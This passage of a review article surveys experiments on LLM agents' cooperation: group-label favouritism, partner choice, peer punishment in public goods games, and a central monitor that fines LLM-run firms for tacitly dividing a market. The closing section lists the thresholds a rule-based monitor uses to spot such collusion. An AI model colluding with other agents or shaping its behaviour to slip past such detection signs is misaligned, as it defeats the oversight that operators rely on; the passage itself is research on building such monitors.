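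Part of this shift occurs because the models gave away more points when they had a history. Without one, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, and an agent that keeps eight points can't favour anyone by more than two. With a history, most models kept less than three, so they had more to divide unequally. Even a label effect that is small in points may therefore reflect a strong preference in how an agent divides the little it gives away.

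To find out what agents learn from history, Chen replaced the real records with scripted ones. When the script showed everyone dividing points equally, every OpenAI model showed between 0 and 1.6 points of favouritism. When the script showed the agent's group favouring the other group, the agent copied this and favoured the other group too. GPT-6 Astra almost always split its points equally in real play, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism.

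A few early biased decisions may therefore lead a population of agents to favour their own groups. If agents begin with a task where they lose nothing by favouring their own group, the group label biases their choices, and later agents treat those choices as the norm. However, the size of this history effect depends on the prompt. It disappeared for GPT-4.1 mini when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, and it persisted under every wording only for nine of the stronger models.

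Chen also let agents change groups, which is closer to choosing partners. Three groups of four had very different wealth, and every agent was offered a move that let it keep its own wealth. Of the 15 OpenAI models, eight never accepted and six accepted at most one offer in ten. Agents in the poor group said they stayed because its members had returned their support.

Some models were more likely to join a richer group when it invited them. GPT-4o accepted 93 per cent of invitations and GPT-4o mini accepted all of them, while six other models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, accepted at most 3 per cent. An invited agent can infer that the new partners want it, so it may accept as much because it expects better treatment as because it is compliant.

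Agents left groups that treated them badly. In one scripted scenario, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along with them. On 14 of the 15 models, at least 92 per cent of the agents then gave up three of their ten points to leave. Without such treatment, agents on 13 models never did so. The victim's attachment to the group recovered more when the other members publicly reprimanded the offenders than when it received an apology or got its points back. Agents on GPT-5.6 Terra later favoured the group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 after no response. Agents on the stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing.

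### Labels for model families

Developers increasingly combine models from several companies, and an agent may see which model each partner runs on. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this information divides a group. The study used 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, which others can download and run.

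In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they repeatedly voted to remove a member until only a few remained. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. All agents shared the same goal and none gained by supporting its own family, so these games were not social dilemmas.

The researchers gave two agents a strong link if one often voted for the candidate that the other had recommended, and looked for clusters in these links. They then used an index to compare the clusters with the model families or the labels. The index is near 0 if the two groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

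| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Election | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | Labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False families | Labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

When the labels were false, the clusters followed the labels rather than the true families, so the agents were not grouping by recognising their own family's writing style. Clusters also formed when the researchers replaced the family names with colours, so the agents did not need any opinion about a particular company's models.

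The divisions hurt the groups' performance. On average across the cooperative tasks, groups with true labels needed about 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more text than groups without labels. They succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent without labels. In a third task, each group elected a leader, whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. Labels lowered the share of correct answers by about a tenth.

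The clusters combine two behaviours, choosing whom to contact and adopting what a contact recommends. A further analysis found that models assigned a higher probability to votes by peers with the same visible label. In an election with no correct answer, a label is an obvious way to narrow the candidates, so this finding does not show that the models liked those peers. If every family tries to unite the group behind one of its own members, several rival blocs form.

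Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, studied belief separately. Twelve open-weight models answered questions that each had one correct answer, after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong one. When nobody had a group label, the models switched from the answer they had given alone to the wrong one in 13.3 per cent of trials.

| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
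|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The increase for a model's own family was not statistically significant (p = 0.0864), although ten of the twelve models showed an increase. Soffer and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to Llama-3.2-3B, which adopted the wrong answer in 40.8 per cent of trials without labels and less often with any label. Without that model, the increase is 4.4 percentage points and clearly significant, but excluding it after seeing the results makes this weaker evidence than a planned exclusion would.

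The evidence that models discount another family is stronger, since the fall from 13.3 to 6.9 per cent was significant (p = 0.0068). The other family was always GPT, so this figure alone can't show whether the models distrust outsiders or GPT in particular. The fall was even larger for the arbitrary colours, which suggests that a label is enough to cause the effect. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, most effects of group identity became too small to detect.

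A correct answer from outside the group could even make the models more likely to err. When one participant from the other group gave the right answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, the models adopted the wrong answer in 21.4 per cent of trials, averaged over the three kinds of group, compared with 16.7 per cent when nobody dissented. An outsider's warning may therefore make a coalition more confident in its mistake, at least if its agents answer without reasoning first.

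### Choosing a partner by personality

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 a task and had it choose one of six candidates to work with. Five candidates each had one prominent personality trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. The sixth had a balanced personality. According to the prompt, all six had the same abilities, tools, speed and cost.

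In 150 trials where the choosing agent had no assigned personality, it picked the conscientious candidate 69 per cent of the time, the open one 22 per cent and the neurotic one 9 per cent, and never picked any of the others. It always chose the open candidate for creative work and usually chose the conscientious one for planning. For analytical tasks, it sometimes preferred the neurotic candidate because that candidate's description mentioned double-checking and noticing risks.

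The researchers then gave the choosing agent one of the five marked personalities. It chose a candidate like itself in 25 of 225 trials (11 per cent), compared with the 17 per cent expected from random choice. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents look for partners who complement them.

The comparison with random choice partly reflects which candidates were popular. Agents without a personality never chose extraverted or agreeable candidates, so extraverted and agreeable agents were unlikely to choose their own type often. We can instead calculate how often agents of the five types would have chosen their own type if they had the same preferences as the agents without a personality.

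| Personality of the choosing agent | Expected choices of own type | Actual choices of own type |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 31 of 45 | 13 of 45 |
| Open | 10 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| Neurotic | 4 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Extraverted | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Agreeable | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

Almost all of the shortfall comes from conscientious agents, which often chose an open or neurotic partner instead. Their stated reason was that such a partner could supply ideas or catch errors. The evidence that agents seek complementary partners is therefore good for one personality on one model and weak for the others.

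The agents did not choose the agreeable candidate in any of the 375 trials. It was described as warm and cooperative but also as reluctant to disagree, and that reluctance may have discouraged the agents from choosing it. They also had little reason to value cooperativeness in this task, because the partner could not defect. An agent that needed a partner to share its losses might choose differently.

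### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies comes from differences in what resemblance is useful for in each task. Similarity increases cooperation in the first study, labels divide groups in another, and agents in the last avoid partners like themselves.

| Study | What the agent decides | What resemblance can tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues | Whether to cooperate | How the partner will probably act |
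| Long and Teplica | How much to contribute | How the partner may act, but not its instructions |
| Chen | How to divide points | Nothing, unless groups have behaved differently |
| Del Giudice and colleagues | How to vote and whom to contact | Whom others may rally behind |
| Soffer and colleagues | Which answer to believe | Little about who is right |
| Wang and colleagues | Whom to work with | That the partner has the same strengths |

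In a prisoner's dilemma, a partner that reasons like the agent itself is useful because its decision is easier to predict. A similar partner adds less to a task that needs several skills, so an agent could sensibly prefer one that reasons differently for that kind of work.

Labels seem to have a much stronger effect in the voting games than in Chen's task. This may be because agents in Chen's task have to give up something of their own to favour a peer with the same label, while agents in the voting games give up nothing. If so, the clusters should weaken when agents have to give something up for each vote that follows the label. Nobody has tested this, and the difference could also arise because the two studies used different models.

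The prompt's wording matters as well as the task. Long and Teplica's game had the same payoffs under both wordings, but the effect of facing oneself changed in size and sometimes in direction. Similarly, Kundu and colleagues found that Gemma stopped cooperating at almost every level of similarity when the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed instead of the percentage by which they were similar.

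None of these experiments tested the same labels under different enforcers, so they can't show whether shared identity matters most when reputation is the only sanction, as shared religion did among the villagers.

### How records and exit sort cooperators together

Agents that know how others have behaved can predict their behavior without labels. If agents can also leave bad partners, cooperators gradually end up with one another, even without fines.

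A large population could play the prisoner's dilemma above, with half the agents always cooperating and half always defecting. They start in random pairs. After each round, pairs of cooperators stay together, while all other pairs split up and their members draw new partners at random. Agents know nothing about a new partner's past.

| Round | Cooperators paired with a cooperator | Defectors paired with a cooperator | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
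|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Cooperators earn more per round than defectors from the fourth round on, and more in total by the end of the seventh. They do better once their chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds a defector's by more than one half. The similarity calculation has the same threshold because in both cases a cooperator is more likely to have a cooperating partner.

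Public records speed this up. If everyone can see who defected in the first round, the cooperators find one another immediately. From the second round, cooperators earn 2 points a round and defectors earn 1, so cooperators have the higher total after three rounds instead of seven.

This only works if a record stays attached to the agent that earned it. In Chen's experiment, agents still favoured their own group when the labels were hidden, because they recognised individual members. When Chen also renamed the candidates, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of 15 models. A defector that can return under a new name likewise escapes its record.

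Choosing partners by their records can also shut out agents that have not had time to build a record. When agents on the stronger models divided points between an established member of their group and a newcomer, they gave the established member about nine points and the newcomer about one. If new agents can only earn a good record by interacting with others, a coalition that relies on records needs some way to give them their first interactions.

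*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which LLM agents form opinions of one another from their own dealings and from gossip, then decide whom to connect with or drop. The paper reports that cooperators formed clusters and exploitative agents became isolated, as in the example above. It also reports that cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85, but this result is unconfirmed, so it is not a reliable estimate of how much reputation helps. Even an accurate comparison of agents with and without the whole system would not separate the effect of gossip from that of cutting links.

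Agents may not always need to be selective about their partners. In *Outcome-based Partner Selection in Collective Risk Dilemmas*, Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2019) studied groups of people and robots that had to reach a common target. People preferred a cooperative robot as their next partner only if their group had just failed. In the paper's mathematical model, agents that insisted on cooperators only after a failure had an advantage over agents that always or never insisted on them.

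This strategy makes sense when a group can reach its target despite a free-rider. Rejecting the free-rider after a success might leave the group with too few members, while accepting it after a failure invites another failure. The human result concerns people choosing robots, and the model assumes that successful strategies spread, so neither shows that LLM agents would choose this way. The collective-risk experiments with LLMs described earlier used fixed groups, so their agents could not change partners after a failure.

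### When a label conflicts with a record

Of these experiments, only Chen's directly tests whether an agent goes by a partner's group label or individual record when the two conflict. In the scripted history, each group generally favoured its own members. But one member of the agent's group had given the agent between 0 and 2 points out of 10 every time, while one member of the other group had given it between 8 and 10. The agent then divided ten points among these two and itself.

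Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured it by almost nine points, and GPT-4o by just over one. The four smallest models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini) favoured the member of their own group despite its record. Among the Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 clearly favoured the outsider, while Haiku 4.5 was almost evenly divided.

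In this test, the agents saw the candidates' names but had to remember their groups from the history. When Chen displayed the group labels next to the names, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o began to slightly favour their own group. A visible label can therefore outweigh a candidate's record for mid-sized models that would otherwise follow the record.

The stronger models generally give more weight to an individual's record than to its label. Almost every model gave nothing to a member of its own group that had cheated, but hardly changed how it treated the rest of the group.

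The label matters more when an agent has no record to go by. After agents moved to a new group, 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one. Labels may therefore influence which coalitions form among agents that have never met, and records may influence which of those coalitions last. This is an inference from how Chen's agents divided points between two candidates, neither of which they had to rely on afterwards.

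## Do AI agents punish defectors themselves?

An agent can refuse further favours to a cheat without giving anything up, as most of the agents in Chen's experiment did. Punishing is harder to explain, because the punisher gives something up and the whole group shares the benefit. Peer punishment sustains cooperation only if some agents accept that loss and punish low contributors, and the agents they punish then contribute more. If punishment does not raise contributions in an experiment, the agents may have punished too little or punished the wrong agents, or those punished may not have responded.

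### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which students gradually moved to the group with sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model chose between a group with sanctions and one without. They then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into their group's pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one.

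| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
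| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
| Students in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | – |

The first four models in the table, which are ordinary LLMs, contributed between 69 and 94 per cent of their tokens. The reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, contributed between 27 and 63 per cent. The results show that these reasoning models cooperated less, but this is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, that reasoning itself is the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from three developers, and o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned at greater length.

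Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the students did the opposite. Rewards are a weak incentive in this game. In a group of seven, each contributed token returns about 0.23 to the contributor, so a member that contributes all 20 tokens loses about 15.4. To offset that loss, the six other members would each have to give a contributor between two and three more reward tokens than they gave a free-rider. With punishment, it would be enough for each of them to spend less than one token on the free-rider. Rewards also have to continue in rounds when everybody contributes.

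However, agents can have a low ratio of punishments to rewards and still punish regularly, if they also give many rewards. The amount of punishment can be estimated from the agents' average earnings, because rewards only move tokens between members, while each punishment destroys four tokens. Llama 3.3 70B's agents earned about 4.4 tokens a round less than their contributions would have brought them, which corresponds to roughly one punishment per agent each round. GPT-4o's agents lost almost nothing, so they hardly punished at all.

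The experiment can't show that sanctions caused the high contributions, because the researchers never made every agent play without them. GPT-4o mini contributed more than GPT-4o although it joined the group with sanctions much less often. In a single run, the researchers reduced the effect of a punishment from three tokens to one, and Llama 3.3 70B still contributed 18.8. When they instead raised the price of a punishment to three tokens, Llama contributed 18.5. Making punishment weaker or more expensive should have lowered Llama's contributions if the threat of punishment had been keeping them up.

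Joining the group with sanctions is also an imperfect sign of wanting to punish defectors. According to the paper, only members of that group received the extra 20 tokens. The models' average earnings imply that everyone received them, but an agent that believed only members would had another reason to join. An alternative version of the prompt stated this advantage outright, but o1-mini still joined only 29 per cent of the time.

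Some agents may have avoided punishing because they feared revenge. When the researchers had GPT-4o classify the agents' written explanations for punishments and rewards, 31 per cent of those from models whose cooperation grew or stayed high mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. This fear had little basis, because agents received new identifiers every round, so a target could not find its punisher again.

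### What newer models do

These results date from January to March 2025. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) later tested twelve open-weight models, including newer ones from the Qwen3 generation. Four agents played ten rounds with the usual 20 tokens, and in one version they could pay one point to remove three from another member.

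Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models started with contributions close to people's, but none ended with contributions close to people's. The first round is the easiest to imitate because a model may have read what people usually contribute. Later rounds depend on how players respond to one another, and punishment can work only through those responses.

This study provides little evidence on whether reasoning makes agents less willing to punish, because Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, and the one model trained to reason completed only part of the tests. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* cites *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) for the finding that models tuned for reasoning free-ride more in public goods games. It also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which cooperation varied forty-eight-fold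 across 25 models, so a model's age or general ability is a poor predictor of how it will play. None of these punishment experiments included the closed frontier models released in 2026.

### Punishing when others are watching

A punisher may gain a reputation that makes up for what it pays. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested this with simulated agents in a game where an unaffected observer can pay to punish a player who treated another unfairly. Another agent then decides how much money to entrust to the observer. Like people, agents entrusted more to observers who had punished. Observers punished 16 percentage points less often when nobody would find out, and the paper interprets this difference as the share of punishment motivated by reputation.

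However, the agents that handed out the money took past punishment into account only when the prompt told them to consider their partner's earlier behaviour. Otherwise they trusted everyone equally, so an observer that paid to punish would have gained no trust. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could not earn a reputation either, because their identifiers changed every round. They might have punished more if their identifiers had stayed the same, but that would also have made revenge possible.

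The cost of punishing may affect LLMs' decisions less than it would if they were only maximizing their own earnings. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and LLMs saw one player divide 30 points with another and could then spend 0 to 9 points to punish the divider. They made 60 such decisions and also reported their emotions. The paper concludes that the models gave emotion priority over cost. A model's report of outrage may help predict when it will spend points to punish, even though the report does not establish that the model feels anything.

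### Punishment that misses the free-riders

Po Han Teo, an independent researcher, tested peer punishment most directly in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026. He repeated Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's experiment with six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) Agents played in groups of four for ten rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens a round. In the version with punishment, an agent could assign up to ten points to each other member of its group. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

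Teo compared contributions in the final round with and without punishment. He also estimated how the punishment an agent received changed with each additional token it contributed. This slope should be negative if agents punish free-riders, while a positive slope indicates antisocial punishment. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it handed out in the next, as a measure of retaliation.

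| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Punishment per extra token contributed | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any of the six model sizes. Among people, according to the figures Teo uses, it raises final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Part of this difference arises because people gradually stop contributing without punishment, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose, so there was less decline for punishment to prevent. But the largest model contributed only eight of 20 tokens, so it could have given much more.

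Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more heavily than low ones. If the slope counts punishment points, an agent on the 1.5-billion model that contributed one more token lost 0.6 tokens in the public goods game and another 1.9 to punishment. Punishment therefore made contributing even less profitable. On the largest model, contributing one more token saved the agent about 0.75 tokens in punishment, slightly more than the 0.6 it lost in the game. An agent trying to increase its earnings should then have contributed more, but contributions did not rise.

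The prompts may explain the near-zero correlations. Teo says the appendix reproduces every prompt an agent received. The prompts for choosing a contribution list earlier contributions and earnings, but do not mention that other members can punish. The prompt for choosing whom to punish lists only the current round's contributions, not any punishment the agent has received. If these prompts are complete, an agent could have noticed punishment only as a drop in its earnings, and it had no information on which to base revenge. The correlations would then result from the design and be little evidence of whether LLM agents retaliate.

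Teo describes the antisocial punishment as a reflex because it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. This holds for the 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, whose first-round slopes were 1.41 and 1.04. The 7-billion-parameter model's first-round slope was −0.54, so it punished low contributors at first and high contributors only later.

Some of this antisocial punishment may be a copying error. The prompt lists each member's contribution, such as 14, 8 and 11 tokens, and then asks how much to punish each member. A small model that repeats the numbers it has just read, or gives larger answers for larger numbers, would punish the highest contributor most. A researcher could test this by listing how much each member kept instead of how much it contributed. If the models are copying, they should then punish the free-riders most.

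### The same sanction under four names

Teo also renamed the sanction in the prompt without changing its price or effect. The new name affected how much agents contributed in the final round.

| Parameters (billions) | No sanction | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
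| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Contributions differed between labels by up to 4.8 tokens on the 14-billion-parameter model, about twice the largest drop in the main comparison, which used the label "deduction". With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model even contributed slightly more than it did without any sanction. Harsher labels did not consistently raise or lower contributions, and "punishment" produced the highest contributions of the four on three models. The sanction's economic cost was the same under all four labels, so it cannot explain these differences, although Teo concludes that the cost, rather than the label, lowered contributions.

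Bin Tareaf found a similar sensitivity in the prisoner's dilemma, where swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. If a change of name can produce a difference of four tokens, a difference of two tokens between games with and without punishment is hard to interpret.

Teo cautions that agents may have punished more than he reports, because the parser recorded zero when it could not find a number in an agent's free-text answer. He argues that this hardly affects the slopes and correlations because they compare agents with one another. That is correct only if the parser's failures were unrelated to the target's contribution. He also warns that the slopes changed considerably with the wording and describes them as a secondary finding that needs replication.

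### Strategies written into the prompt

In two other simulations, punishment did help cooperation. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, used the diner's dilemma, in which people who have agreed to split a restaurant bill can each order a budget or a premium meal. A diner who orders the premium meal enjoys all of it but pays only part of the extra price. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four, ten times in all. The researchers assigned each agent one of four strategies from a mathematical model that Boyd and Richerson published in 1992:

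- Moralists order the budget meal and punish both defectors and anyone who fails to punish.
- Cooperator-punishers order the budget meal and punish defectors only.
- Easy-going cooperators order the budget meal and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the premium meal until somebody punishes them, then cooperate without punishing others.

Moralists are Boyd and Richerson's answer to second-order free-riding.

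After each meal, the simulation compared an agent with a randomly chosen other agent and decided by formula whether it would adopt the other's strategy. If π is what each has earned, agent A copies agent B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(πA − πB))

An agent that is one point behind has a 73 per cent chance of switching, and one that is three points behind has a 95 per cent chance. Because agents imitate each other so readily, a few fines can change the whole population within a few rounds.

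The researchers tried two starting populations under three punishment rules and ran each combination once.

| Starting population | Model sets the amounts | Punisher pays 1, target loses 3 | Punisher pays 1, target loses 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
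| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

Cooperation won whenever the researchers fixed the amounts. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues take this as evidence that LLM simulations can reproduce the evolution of cooperation in Boyd and Richerson's model. But the LLM made few of the important decisions. The researchers prompted punishers to punish and reluctant cooperators to cooperate after being punished, and the LLM followed its assigned strategy in every choice of meal. No agent's strategy was to keep defecting after punishment. The formula, rather than the LLM, then spread the strategies that earned more.

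The model could decide only the size of the punishment, and only in two runs. The punishers disappeared in both. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that the model set penalties too low to outweigh the gain from defecting. This is the most informative result for agents that have to design their own sanctions, although it rests on just those two runs with one model from 2024. The takeover by reluctant cooperators doesn't prove that everyone kept ordering premium meals, since those already punished were supposed to cooperate from then on.

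### Fishing under a shared norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated ten villagers who fish in one lake. The lake holds at most 300 fish, and the stock regrows fastest when the lake is half full. It can then replace about 45 fish a round at the higher of the paper's two growth rates and 15 at the lower, or 4.5 and 1.5 per villager. Villagers who catch too little starve, and a run ends at the first death or when the stock collapses. Villagers can punish one another, copy or learn from those who do better, and vote on a common fishing norm.

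The researchers tested the effect of punishment only on villagers controlled by fixed rules. Each had a set probability of inspecting another villager and of punishing it for exceeding the agreed catch. When the researchers switched punishment off after round 15, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner. But under the settings listed in the paper's table, punishers lose nothing by punishing, so second-order free-riding could not arise. The table also gives selfish villagers a much higher probability of punishing than altruistic ones, although the text describes them as punishing less.

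The villagers run by LLMs had more freedom. In the prompt, the researchers asked them whether they wanted to punish anyone who had violated their personal standards or the community's, and told them what they would lose by doing so. The villagers were given no formula for the payoffs and had to learn from what happened. The researchers then removed the vote, the information about others' success, or both, but never punishment.

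| Version | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Vote on a norm, no learning from others | 27.1 |
| Learning from others, no vote | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Villagers could punish each other in all three versions, so the option to punish cannot explain the differences between them, and villages with neither mechanism still collapsed early. The vote seems to have helped most. Villagers may have used it to decide how much to fish, or as a common standard for deciding whom to punish. The paper reports no figures on how often LLM villagers punished or whom, so we cannot separate these explanations.

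The simulation provides a counterexample to the claim that reasoning undermines cooperation. When fish were plentiful, villages run by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than those run by any other model, often to the limit of 50 rounds. Villages run by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Survival is a different measure from generosity, because a village also fails if its members fish too little. A model that reasons about the lake may preserve it out of self-interest, but in a one-round public goods game the same reasoning leads it to contribute nothing.

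### Given strategies and free choices

The studies appear to disagree about whether punishment works, but they differ in who decides to punish.

| Study | Who decides to punish | Compared with no or weaker punishment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | The agents | Weaker punishment, one run | Llama's contributions unchanged |
| Teo | The agents | No punishment | Contributions slightly lower |
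| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | The assigned strategy | Different penalties | Punishers win when researchers fix the amounts |
| Gupta and colleagues, rule-based villagers | A fixed rule | Punishment switched off | Cooperation fades without it |
| Gupta and colleagues, LLM villagers | The agents | No | Effect unknown |

Punishment clearly helped only where the researchers supplied the punishing strategy. This supports the idea that agents left to themselves punish too little or the wrong members. *Internal vs. External* (2026) also supports this, since agents that discussed their own rules in 30 runs never proposed that members pay to punish one another.

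But the two successful simulations also built in how agents responded to punishment. Reluctant cooperators reformed because they were prompted to, and both simulations used a formula to spread successful strategies. In Teo's experiment, agents chose how to respond, apparently without knowing that others could punish them. The difference in results could therefore come from how agents punish, how they react to punishment, or whether poor performers copy better ones. The studies also used different games and models, so comparing them cannot show which of these explains the difference.

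An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the game and the model the same across three versions. In the first, agents would decide freely whom to punish. In the second, researchers would instruct them to punish anyone who contributed less than the group's average. In the third, a program would impose those same punishments without charging agents for them. Every prompt would describe the punishment stage before agents contributed and list any punishment they had received. If contributions rose only when the researchers or the program chose the targets, the agents would be poor punishers but would respond to sanctions. If contributions stayed flat in all three versions, better punishers would not help, and neither would a central monitor that imposed fines of the same size.

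## What does a central monitor with sanctions change?

A central monitor decides whom to punish and how much, two decisions that agents in the peer experiments often made badly. It does not change what a member gains by defecting, so it still has to fine the right members and set fines that outweigh that gain.

### When a fine deters

In the four-player public goods game, a member that keeps its 20 tokens gains 12. If the monitor catches every defector, a fine of 12 cancels the gain. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to be 24, because a defector then loses 12 on average. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the condition for deterrence as

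pS ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that the monitor finds evidence and acts on it, *S* is what the sanction then costs the agent, and Δπ is what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Both sides have to cover the same period. The paper defines Δπ as the gain in one round, but *p* as the chance of a sanction within a monitoring window. If the window lasts four rounds, a defector can collect 48 tokens before the monitor acts, and at a detection rate of one half the fine has to be 96.

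The condition also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor sometimes fines compliant members, they have less reason to comply. If *q* is the probability that it fines a compliant member, the condition becomes (p − q) × S ≥ Δπ.

| Defectors fined | Compliant members fined | Smallest fine that deters | Average loss of a compliant member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 24 | 0 |
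| 50% | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 50% | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | No fine deters | – |

In the fourth row, a member of a fully cooperating group keeps on average 14 of its 32 tokens, fewer than the 20 it would have if nobody had contributed. Even a 10 per cent false-alarm rate can mean that most fines are mistaken. If ten of 100 members defect, the monitor in the third row fines five defectors and nine compliant members.

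This matters only if the agent weighs the odds. Most models in the collective-risk game hardly responded to the odds, so a model might react to the existence of a fine but ignore how likely it is.

### Two firms that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a Cournot market, a model in which firms choose quantities and the price depends on total supply, using the game from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two firms run by LLMs each make up to 100 units per round across two products. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each product's price is $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it that the two firms supply.

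The competitive benchmark is the point where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantities. Under these costs, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, the price is $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

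The firms cannot talk to each other, but both see past quantities, prices and profits, and each keeps notes on its plans. Their division of the market is a coalition, and each firm is tempted to defect from it. A firm that also made 20 units of its rival's product would earn $2,000, while the rival's profit would fall to $1,200. As in a price cartel, defecting means competing, so the monitor's job here is to break up the coalition.

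### How the monitor works

The rules form a "governance graph", a public list of the statuses a firm can have and the events that move it from one to another. A firm starts out active and can then be warned, fined and suspended. A file fixed before the first round contains this list, the fines and the conditions for recovery, and the enforcement software can take only the steps in that file.

A program called the Oracle examines the public market data every round. It uses fixed thresholds, without an LLM, to look for four signs:

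- Firms change their output sharply in the same direction at the same time.
- The firms' quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a product.
- A firm specialises in one product.

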